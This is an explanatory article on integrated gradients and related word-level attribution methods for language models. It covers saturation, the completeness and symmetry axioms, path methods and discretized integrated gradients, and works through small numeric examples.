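# Integrated gradients and its variants for language models, and the averaging of attribution methods

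## What a word-level attribution is

A word-level attribution gives each word of a text a score for how much it contributed to a language model's output. Suppose a model that classifies film reviews gives "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.93 probability of being positive. An attribution might assign most of that figure to "superb", a small negative score to "thin" and a score near zero to "the". Engineers use these scores to check what a model relies on. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* gives as examples a hospital system that predicts patient risk from doctors' notes and a lender's system that processes loan applications. The lender can use the scores to check whether a word that hints at a protected characteristic drives a refusal.

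Integrated gradients (IG) is one of the most widely used ways to compute these scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) set out its standard form for neural networks of all kinds, and other researchers have since adapted it to text. Many other methods exist, and the score for the same word in the same text often differs between methods. Because there is no agreed way to tell which method is right, some researchers average the scores from several.

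### From text to numbers

Software first splits a language model's input text into tokens, the units that the model reads. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one may be split into several. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned during training. It does arithmetic on these lists, layer by layer, to produce its output, which is also numbers.

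The meaning of a language model's output numbers depends on its design. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of model. Encoder-only models such as BERT process the whole text in both directions and suit tasks like classification. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 write text one token at a time, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 turn one text into another. A BERT classifier outputs a score for each class, while GPT-4 computes a probability for each possible next token at every step.

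An attribution concerns one of these numbers, which the user picks, such as the probability of the class that the model predicted or of one particular next token. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for a network F that takes in n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one. An attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that should carry no information. The definition needs a baseline because saying that "superb" added 0.4 to the probability makes sense only in comparison with some version of the input without "superb".

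For text, the xᵢ are the individual numbers in the embeddings. Many methods therefore first produce hundreds of scores per token, which are usually added into one. When a word spans several tokens, their scores must also be combined, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that tokens of the same word can get quite different scores.

In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to recognise the kind of answer a question requires (a number, a date, a yes or no) and ran IG on its predictions. "How many" scored high for numeric answers, as expected. So did "total number", which suggested a rule they could add to a hand-written system. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", the word "charles" pushed the network towards yes/no. This is presumably an accident of the training questions, the kind of fault that people hope an attribution will expose.

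The scores apply to one text and one model. They don't show how the words worked together, and the 2017 paper acknowledges that it does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. The scores are also not causal claims about the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, count this confusion as a major source of misreading. A high score for "unemployed" in a loan application does not predict what the model would return if the applicant found a job, since a new job would also change other parts of the application. Attribution is also different from asking a chatbot for its reasons, which only produces more generated text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) distinguishes such self-explanations from attribution because they justify an output without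 isolating the inputs that influenced it.

### Gradients, and where they go flat

The gradient of an output with respect to an input number is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. If the gradient is 3, raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. The software used to train neural networks can compute the gradient for every input number in a single backward pass through the network.

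In a linear model, multiplying each input by its gradient gives that input's exact contribution to the output. If the output is 2x₁ − 5x₂, the gradients are the coefficients, 2 and −5, and the contributions are 2x₁ and −5x₂. The gradient times input method applies the same calculation to deep networks.

Deep networks are not linear, though, and the recipe can fail badly. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable:

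f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. So f rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the change. But f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero, and so is gradient times input. If x is the strength of the praise in a review, the gradient at x = 2 measures the effect of adding a little more praise, which is zero because the output already reached its maximum at x = 1.

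This flattening is called saturation, and it occurs in real networks as well as toy functions. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled the brightness of thirty random photographs from zero up to the original and tracked the score that Google's Inception image network gave to its top label. The score levelled off for every photograph, and for most of them by about a fifth of full brightness. Scores taken before the final conversion into probabilities also flattened, so the conversion did not cause the flattening. In a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blanking out those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.9966.

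To explain this saturation, the 2016 paper hypothesizes that important features have large gradients early in training, and that these gradients shrink once the network has learned the features well and the input is far from the boundary between classes. If that is correct, saturation is a normal result of successful training, and there is no obvious reason why language models would be an exception. The paper's measurements, however, are from an image network.

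### The methods

Gradient methods other than the plain gradient exist mostly to get around saturation. IG adds up gradients at many points between the baseline and the real input, so that it includes points where the output is changing steeply as well as points where it is flat; 20 to 300 gradient computations usually suffice. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which compares every neuron's activation on the input with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network in a single backward pass. GradientSHAP averages IG over many baselines drawn from the data. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell use of a model through an interface do not normally provide.

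Removal methods need only the model's outputs. The simplest, leave-one-out, deletes or masks one word, runs the model again and records the change. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each altered text and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to texts close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A word's score is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words. With n words there are 2ⁿ subsets to evaluate, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions use sampling. Even LIME is slow on a large network. In 2016, it took around ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception.

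Text with missing words is unlike the model's usual input, so the output may drop because the input is strange and not because the missing word mattered. Gradients taken at the original input avoid this problem, but they measure the effect of a tiny change, when people usually want to know the effect of the whole word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes both criticisms.

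Another approach uses attention weights. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes how heavily every token should draw on the others. These weights resemble importance scores and need no extra computation. But information also reaches the output by other routes, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 about an older type of network that used attention. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes attention-based methods as simple but often unreliable.

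Two small functions illustrate the differences. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 when the corresponding word is present and 0 when it is absent, and let both words be present. The first function, which follows an example by Shrikumar and colleagues, outputs 1 if at least one word is present. The second, from Sarpong and Commey, outputs 1 only if both are.

| Method | Either word is enough: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | Both words needed: x₁ × x₂ |
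| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| SHAP, reference (0, 0) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Saturation is a problem for removal as well as for gradients. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough to keep the output at 1, leave-one-out gives both words zero, although deleting the pair would take the output from 1 to 0. In the second function, the leave-one-out scores add up to 2 for an output of 1.

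IG and SHAP look safer here, and they agree, but they can give different scores for other functions. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, IG gives the whole output to x₁, the smaller value that sets the minimum, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally between the two. The 2017 paper that introduced IG calls the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". IG's scores can also change with the baseline. For x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1, because only x₂ now differs between the baseline and the input.

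### Faithful and plausible

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94 percent of the posts in a held-out test set. Then they ran LIME on one of its predictions, and the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

That attribution was probably right, though it looks wrong to a reader. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those examples belonged to the atheism class, so the word was a strong cue for that class. Scores that highlighted "God" and "belief" would have looked far more sensible, but they would have hidden the classifier's probable reliance on "Posting".

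Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the attribution. Asking annotators to mark the "correct" words does not help, since their marks record what the model *should* have used.

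### Why the choice is hard

There are several attribution methods because the question "how much did this word contribute?" does not specify what to compare the text with, or whether to nudge the word, delete it or introduce it gradually. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. This is convincing for the toy functions above, but less helpful to an auditor who needs to know which words a loan model relied on. It also does not rule out that some methods describe real models worse than others.

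The disagreements are large in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The team then compared six methods, including IG, LIME and a version of SHAP, on an LSTM, a network design that predates transformers, which sorted news sentences by topic. They took the eleven top-scoring words from each method, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words appeared in both lists at the same rank, which is a strict measure of agreement. When rank was ignored, plain gradients and gradient times input shared only 61 percent of their top words.

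Results on newer models do not clearly favor either gradient scores or attention. *ICE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations, measured faithfulness and found gradient scores well ahead for one model on French text (73.4 percent against 59.6 percent) and attention slightly ahead for another model on German text (82.7 percent against 80.4 percent).

Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The true contributions would show which explanation is right, but they are almost never available for a real model. Practitioners can instead test the methods indirectly, for example by deleting the words a method ranks highest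 and seeing how the output changes, or they can average the methods' scores rather than choose between them.

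## How integrated gradients scores the words of a text

IG avoids the saturation problem by collecting gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of the i-th input number as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As before, F is the output, x is the real input and x′ is the baseline. α is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ, and the integral is the average of that gradient over the whole line. The score is therefore the change in xᵢ from the baseline to the real input, times the average rate at which the output changes with xᵢ along the line.

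For the earlier network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output, whereas gradient times input gave 0.

A computer can't take the gradient at every point on a line, so it takes m evenly spaced points and averages over those:

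IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

Each point requires one forward pass and one backward pass, and the backward pass yields the gradients for all input numbers at once. The number of passes therefore doesn't grow with the length of the text, whereas leave-one-out needs a forward pass for every word. The points don't depend on one another, so software can process them in batches.

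### From embeddings to word scores

IG works on embeddings because no token lies halfway between "good" and "bad". For a text of T tokens, with d numbers in each embedding, the procedure is as follows.

1. Look up the embedding of every token, which gives a grid of T × d numbers.
2. Build a baseline grid of the same size.
3. For each k from 1 to m, compute the grid that lies k/m of the way from the baseline to the text. All tokens move together: at k/m = 0.3, every token is 30 percent of the way to its own embedding.
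4. Run the network on each of these grids and take the gradient of the chosen output with respect to all T × d numbers.
5. Average the gradients over the m grids, and multiply each average by the difference between the text and the baseline at that place in the grid.
6. Add the d scores of each token into one, then add the scores of the tokens that make up each word.

Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a software tutorial, uses IG to compute token scores for DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that here classifies sentences as positive or negative. The tutorial pads each sentence to 256 tokens and represents each token with 768 numbers, so IG produces 196,608 scores per sentence. Adding up the scores within each token leaves 256. The model classifies one of the test sentences, "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you", as negative. Because the sign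 of a score always refers to the output the user chose, here the probability of the *negative* class, words like "dislike" get positive scores and words like "love" get negative ones.

BERT-type models add special markers at the start and end of each text. Seldon leaves these markers unchanged in the baseline, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them and their score is zero regardless of how much the model relies on them.

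Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which every embedding is all zeros. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance. They concede that it is not a valid input to a text network. Other implementations, including Seldon's, use the embedding of a padding or mask token.

The 2017 paper also applies IG to Google's neural translation system, scoring the English input separately for each piece of a German output word. When the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen", "morning" received most of the score for "morgen", and "and" received most of the score for "und".

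The last step joins word pieces by adding their scores, as in the step before it. If a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into three tokens with scores of 0.10, −0.05 and −0.40, the word's score is −0.35. Averaging the pieces or keeping only the largest would break completeness, because the scores would no longer add up to the change in the output.

### Signed and absolute scores

Adding the numbers within a token lets positive and negative contributions cancel. Some users take absolute values, either of the token's total or of each number before adding. The choice can change which word ranks highest. Suppose each embedding has three numbers, and one token has the scores 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 while another has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The signed totals are 0.2 and 0.3, so the second token ranks higher. If the absolute values are added instead, the totals are 1.0 and 0.3, and the first token ranks higher.

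There are good reasons to use the signed sum when explaining a single prediction. The axes along which a model stores its embeddings are mostly arbitrary, and rotating them (with a matching change to the network) does not change the model's outputs. The rotation also leaves the signed sum unchanged, but it changes the sum of absolute values. The signed sum is also in the same units as the model's output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that completeness gives the sign and size of a score their meaning, so a score of −0.2 means that the input lowered the output by 0.2 on the way from the baseline.

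Taking the absolute value of the finished word score is a milder step. It would rank "love" and "dislike" in Seldon's sentence by the size of their scores, ignoring their sign. This helps show which words affected the model's output at all, but it is poorly suited to showing which words led the model to predict "negative", because "love" counted against that prediction.

Positive and negative scores can also cancel when averaged over many texts, so a feature that raises the output in one text and lowers it in another can have an average score of zero. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post on using IG to trace influence between the internal layers of a network, describes this problem and avoids it by squaring the scores, averaging them and taking the square root. The resulting scores no longer satisfy completeness.

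### "Not good" as a worked example

A model with one number per word is small enough to calculate by hand. Let a stand for "not" and b for "good", with 0 for absent and 1 for present, and let the output be a sentiment score:

F(a, b) = b − 2ab

| Text | a | b | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | −1 |

"Good" alone is positive, "not" alone is neutral, and together they are negative. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), so the points on the line between them are (α, α), with α from 0 to 1.

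The gradient with respect to a is −2b, or −2α on the line. Its average as α goes from 0 to 1 is −1, and a increases by 1, so "not" scores −1. The gradient with respect to b is 1 − 2a, or 1 − 2α on the line. Its average is 0, so "good" scores 0. The scores add up to −1, which is the output for "not good" minus the output for the empty text.

The word "good" scores zero even though it affects the model's output: deleting it would move the output from −1 to 0. On the first half of the line, while "not" is still weak, raising b increases the output, and this contributes +¼. On the second half, "not" is strong enough to reverse the effect, and this contributes −¼. IG adds these contributions, so they cancel. A small IG score can therefore mean either that a word had no effect anywhere on the line or that it had sizeable effects in both directions.

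Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a shortcut that confirms these numbers. With a baseline of zeros, IG divides the value of any product of inputs among them in proportion to their exponents. It therefore assigns the whole value of the term b, which is 1, to "good". The term −2ab has a value of −2, which IG splits equally because the exponents are equal, so each word gets −1. The total is 1 − 1 = 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". In their own example, x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ with both inputs equal to 2, IG assigns 100/101 of the output to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it in half.

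### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues derived IG from a list of conditions, which they called axioms, that any attribution ought to meet. They argued for the method this way, rather than by its scores on tests, because they thought no available test could separate the effects of a bad attribution from those of a badly behaved model or unnatural inputs.

Completeness is the condition that all scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

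Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one number and give different outputs, that number must get a non-zero score. Second, if the network does not depend on a number, that number must score zero, a condition economists call "dummy". Plain gradients fail the first part, as the flat network above shows.

Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same scores, whatever their internal wiring. This sounds too obvious to state, but DeepLIFT violates it. Consider

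f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts differ when x₁ is below 1, but the outer ReLU then returns zero in both networks, so f and g always agree. At the input (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros, both return 1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for either network. DeepLIFT, with its standard rule for passing differences back through a ReLU, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Its scores differ because the chain rule, which makes gradients independent of the wiring, does not hold for the finite differences that DeepLIFT passes back. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT under this rule approaches IG as the differences become small.

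Linearity requires that when a network is a weighted sum of other networks, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. For example, if a network averages the outputs of two classifiers, its scores must be the average of theirs. IG meets this condition because the gradient of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the gradients. It follows that a word's scores for the two classes of a yes/no classifier are equal in size and opposite in sign, since the two probabilities always add up to 1.

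Two inputs are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the network's output. Symmetry requires these inputs to get equal scores when their values are equal in the text and equal in the baseline. For example, if the output depends only on x₁ + x₂ and both inputs go from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the text, they must get the same score.

### Why the scores add up

The proof of completeness is short. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), the output as a function of the position on the line. By the chain rule,

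g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

We now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the IG scores, by definition. The left-hand side becomes g(1) − g(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which equals F(x) − F(x′). The general version, for paths of any shape, is called the gradient theorem.

The proof needs F to be smooth enough, but the 2017 paper required only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, objected that this is too weak because of Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Integrating its slope therefore gives 0 instead of 1. They required instead that there be a limit on how steep F can be and that F be differentiable at almost every point of the line itself. A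 function can be differentiable almost everywhere and still have no gradient on the line. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, so its gradient doesn't exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

This hardly matters in practice, because a line that crosses a kink causes no problem, and a line runs along a kink only if there is an exact coincidence between inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that if every ReLU in a network is replaced with a smooth approximation, the IG scores converge to those of the original network as the approximation gets closer to the ReLU, as long as the line does not run along kinks.

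### How many steps

Completeness holds exactly for the integral but only approximately for the finite sum, so the gap between the two measures the numerical error. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral. They advise users to compare the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and increase m if the two are too far apart. Their highly nonlinear translation system needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution for language models, gives 50 to 300 runs as typical and lists the same comparison among its sanity checks.

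For "not good", the finite sum gives −1 − 1/m for "not" and −1/m for "good", so the total is too low by 2/m:

| Steps | "not" | "good" | Total | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −1.100 | −0.100 | −1.200 | 20% |
| 40 | −1.025 | −0.025 | −1.050 | 5% |
| 100 | −1.010 | −0.010 | −1.020 | 2% |
| Exact integral | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With ten steps, "good" appears to have a small negative effect, but this is a numerical error. It arises because the points k/m include the real input but not the baseline, so they are slightly too far along the line. Using the midpoint of each interval would give the exact answer here with a single step, since both gradients change at a constant rate. Seldon uses Gauss–Legendre integration with 50 steps, choosing the points and their weights to make the approximation more accurate.

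The check can miss errors in individual scores because they can cancel in the total. For the function a² − b² at (1, 1), ten steps give scores of 1.1 and −1.1 instead of 1 and −1, but the total is exactly right. A percentage error is also useless when the text and the baseline produce nearly the same output, because it is divided by the difference between the two outputs. Recomputing with twice as many steps and comparing the scores word by word addresses both problems and takes little computation.

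Passing the completeness check shows that the sum is close to the integral, but it doesn't show that the line or the baseline was a sensible choice, because completeness holds for every baseline and for many lines.

### Other paths

Nothing in the proof of completeness requires the line to be straight. Let γ(α) be any path that starts at the baseline when α = 0 and ends at the real input when α = 1. The score of the i-th input along that path is

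∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × (dγᵢ/dα) dα

where dγᵢ/dα is the speed at which the i-th number is changing. On a straight line that speed is constant and equal to xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which can move outside the integral, and the formula becomes IG. Attributions of this form are called path methods.

In the "not good" model, every path runs from one corner of a square to the opposite corner, and the detours matter a great deal:

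| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | "not" | "good" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line (IG) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "good" first, then "not" | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| "not" first, then "good" | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If "good" is added first, it scores +1, and "not" scores −2 because it lowers the output from 1 to −1. Adding "not" first leaves the output unchanged, so "not" scores 0 and "good" scores −1.

For the product x₁ × x₂, Lerma and Lucas picture the score of x₁ as the area under the path and the score of x₂ as the area above it. The same works for "not good", with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical. If A is the area under the path, "not" scores −2A and "good" scores 2A − 1. As long as neither a nor b ever decreases along the path, A can be anything from 0 to 1. So "not" can get any score from −2 to 0, and "good" any score from −1 to 1, and completeness holds in every case.

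The other axioms don't narrow this down much. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that changing the path preserves completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance, and may break only symmetry. Linearity also holds as long as the path does not depend on the network. Weighted averages over paths are allowed too, because if each path's scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so do the averaged scores. The Shapley value is an average of this kind, with one path for each order of adding the words. For "not good" there are two orders, and averaging the last two rows of the table gives −1 and 0, the same as IG. The two methods agree here because a and b have equal exponents in the product term.

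### Is the straight path special?

Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims in 2017, neither of which is true as stated. The first was that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the zero-score part of sensitivity. The second was that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. If both were true, IG would be the one correct method for anyone who accepts the axioms and wants a single path.

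The 2017 paper based its claim about path methods on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. In the cost-sharing problem, several parties share a project, F(x) is the cost of meeting their demands x, and a rule sets how much each party pays. IG corresponds to a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley described in 1974. Friedman proved that a rule satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy condition exactly when it is a weighted average of path methods whose paths never decrease any demand. But his theorem covers only costs that never fall when demand rises and payments that are never negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, pointed out that neural networks don't fit this setting, because their outputs can fall as inputs rise and attributions must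 sometimes be negative.

The mismatch allows some strange methods. Take the product ab, with the input (1, 1), and a path that goes once around the whole square before going to the input, moving right, up, left, down, right and up. The first time b rises, its score increases by 1. Then a falls back to zero while b is still 1, which lowers a's score by 1. Over the whole path, a scores −1 and b scores 2. The total is 1, as completeness requires, and all four conditions hold. Yet a has a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output on this square. Adding more laps can make the scores arbitrarily large in magnitude.

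Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their real values. The admissible methods are then again exactly those that take a weighted average of the scores from paths that never move backward. To prove this, they add a steep linear function to the network so that the sum never decreases, apply Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtract the linear function's scores, which are the same under every admissible method.

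The claim about symmetry has a different gap. The 2017 proof uses a path on which two inputs have equal values at the start and end but differ in between, and a symmetric function that is flat except where they differ. The two inputs then get different scores, which violates symmetry. This is sound, but it covers only inputs with equal baselines and equal final values. Lerma and Lucas give a family of paths that are straight whenever two inputs meet both conditions and curved otherwise, so the paths satisfy symmetry without being IG. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it. However, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes a practical method that adapts its path to the network, and its appendix includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry.

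Taken literally, the symmetry axiom puts almost no constraint on how to score a real sentence, because it applies only to inputs that are equal and interchangeable. Two numbers in a pair of word embeddings are almost never exactly equal, and swapping them almost always changes a language model's output at least slightly.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap in 2023 by adding affine scale invariance, which means that changing an input's units must not change its score. A model that takes a temperature should yield the same attribution in Fahrenheit or Celsius, provided that the model is adjusted to match. The path must therefore have the same shape for every input. One can then rescale any problem so that all baselines are 0 and all final values are 1. Symmetry applies in exactly this case, and it requires all the inputs to stay equal along the path. The straight line is the only single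 path without backward moves that satisfies both conditions. The Shapley value also satisfies them, but only because it averages many paths.

The same paper proves that IG is unique under other sets of axioms, some of which also exclude the Shapley value. One set includes proportionality, which requires each input's score to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is all zeros. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (1, 3), IG gives 16 and 48, in the ratio 1 to 3, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a network. They also doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and treat the axioms as a guide to when IG is preferable.

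A post by Apollo Research gives a different argument for the straight-line path. It considers the internal layers of a network, where individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, so a sensible attribution should not depend on the choice of perpendicular axes. One can rotate the axes until the whole activation vector lies along one of them. That axis should then get the entire score, and the others, where the activation is zero, should get none. A path that leaves the straight line moves along some of those other axes, and for some networks it would give them a score. The post presents this argument as a proof sketch. It also assumes that Friedman's theorem settles which methods are admissible, so it needs the same correction as the 2017 claim.

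The argument is much weaker for words than for internal layers. Rotating the axes of a whole sentence mixes "not" and "good" into coordinates that belong to neither word, while word-level attribution is meant to keep them separate. If we allow only rotations within each word's own embedding, the argument still shows that each word should move in a straight line from its baseline, but not that all words should move at the same time. All three paths in the "not good" table meet this weaker requirement.

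People also disagree about the other axioms. In the comments under Apollo Research's post, one reader argues that nobody needs completeness and sees no reason to care about gradients at the baseline. Someone replies that scores without some such bound would hardly count as attributions. Both say they are not confident.

The scoring rule for a given path seems settled. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, prove that once the path is fixed, the path integral above is the only rule that satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy condition and some technical requirements. They conclude that researchers should stop adjusting the formula and ask which path to use. For images, they learn the path from data. The choice of path matters in language models because nearly every point on the straight line, including the all-zero baseline where it starts, is an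 embedding that doesn't belong to any word.

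## Discretized integrated gradients and paths that stay near real words

During training, a language model processes only the embeddings of tokens in its fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, objected that IG takes nearly all of its gradients at points between these embeddings. The model still returns an output at such points, but that output was never evaluated during training, so the gradient may have little to do with how the model treats real text.

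This raises suspicion but doesn't prove an error, because networks often behave sensibly between their training examples. However, for models that generate text, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports distortions at points close to an all-zero baseline, where attention collects on a few tokens that mainly absorb it, and suggests that these distortions contribute to IG's weak results on such models.

Sanyal and Ren's discretized integrated gradients (DIG) replaces the straight-line path with a bent one whose points lie close to the embeddings of real words.

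### The sum and its condition

DIG is a path method, so its scores come from the general path integral given earlier. Let x¹, x², …, xᵐ⁺¹ be the points of the path, where x¹ is the baseline, xᵐ⁺¹ is the real text, and the raised numbers are labels, not powers. Then

DIGᵢ(x) ≈ Σₖ ∂F(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ), for k = 1, …, m

The formula multiplies the gradient at each point by the step from that point to the next. If the points are evenly spaced on a straight line, every step equals (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m, and the formula becomes the finite sum for IG, except that it uses the gradient at the start of each step instead of the end. The DIG code in tint, a Python library of attribution methods, gives the final point a step of zero, so the gradient at the real text doesn't affect the scores.

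Sanyal and Ren impose one condition on the path, which is that it must be monotonic. Every number in the embedding has to move from its baseline value towards its final value without overshooting or turning back. If x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ, then x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢʲ ≤ xᵢᵏ ≤ xᵢ whenever j < k, and the inequalities reverse if x′ᵢ > xᵢ. They require this because, they say, the sum approximates the integral only on a monotonic path.

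To measure how close a path stays to real words, they define the word-approximation error. For a word whose path has the points w¹, …, wᵐ, it is

WAE = (1/m) × Σₖ min over v in V of ‖wᵏ − v‖

where V is the set of all embeddings in the vocabulary. In words, it is the distance from each point to the nearest real token, averaged over the path. The error of a sentence is the average over its words. A path made up entirely of real tokens has an error of zero.

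### How DIG builds a path

The algorithm treats each word separately and works backwards, from the word to the baseline.

1. Once per model, list the K nearest tokens to every token in the vocabulary.
2. Start at the word's own embedding, w.
3. Choose one of w's neighbours as the anchor, a.
4. Monotonize the anchor. Keep every number in a that lies between the corresponding numbers in w and the baseline w′. Replace every other number with w − (w − w′)/m, which is 1/m of the way from w to the baseline. The result, c, is the next point on the path.
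5. Make a the new w, and repeat from step 3 until the path has enough points.

There are two rules for choosing the anchor. Greedy monotonizes every neighbour and picks the one that moves the least. MaxCount picks the neighbour with the most numbers already in range. They can disagree, as a made-up example with three numbers per embedding shows. Let w be (0.8, 0.2, −0.6), let the baseline be all zeros, and let m be 10:

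| Neighbour | Embedding | After monotonizing | Numbers in range | Distance moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.6, 0.5, −0.3) | (0.6, 0.18, −0.3) | 2 | 0.32 |
| B | (0.9, 0.22, −0.5) | (0.72, 0.18, −0.5) | 1 | 0.18 |

MaxCount picks A, because only one of its numbers needs changing. Greedy picks B, because its two changes are small.

Taken literally, step 5 can make the path turn back. Suppose the anchor A becomes the new w. Its second number is 0.5, so the next point's second number can be anything from 0 to 0.5, such as 0.4. But the path already has a point at 0.18, and the word itself is at 0.2, so the path would turn back and go past the word. Sanyal and Ren write that later rounds use both the previous anchor and the adjusted point. Searching around a but monotonizing relative to c would avoid the problem.

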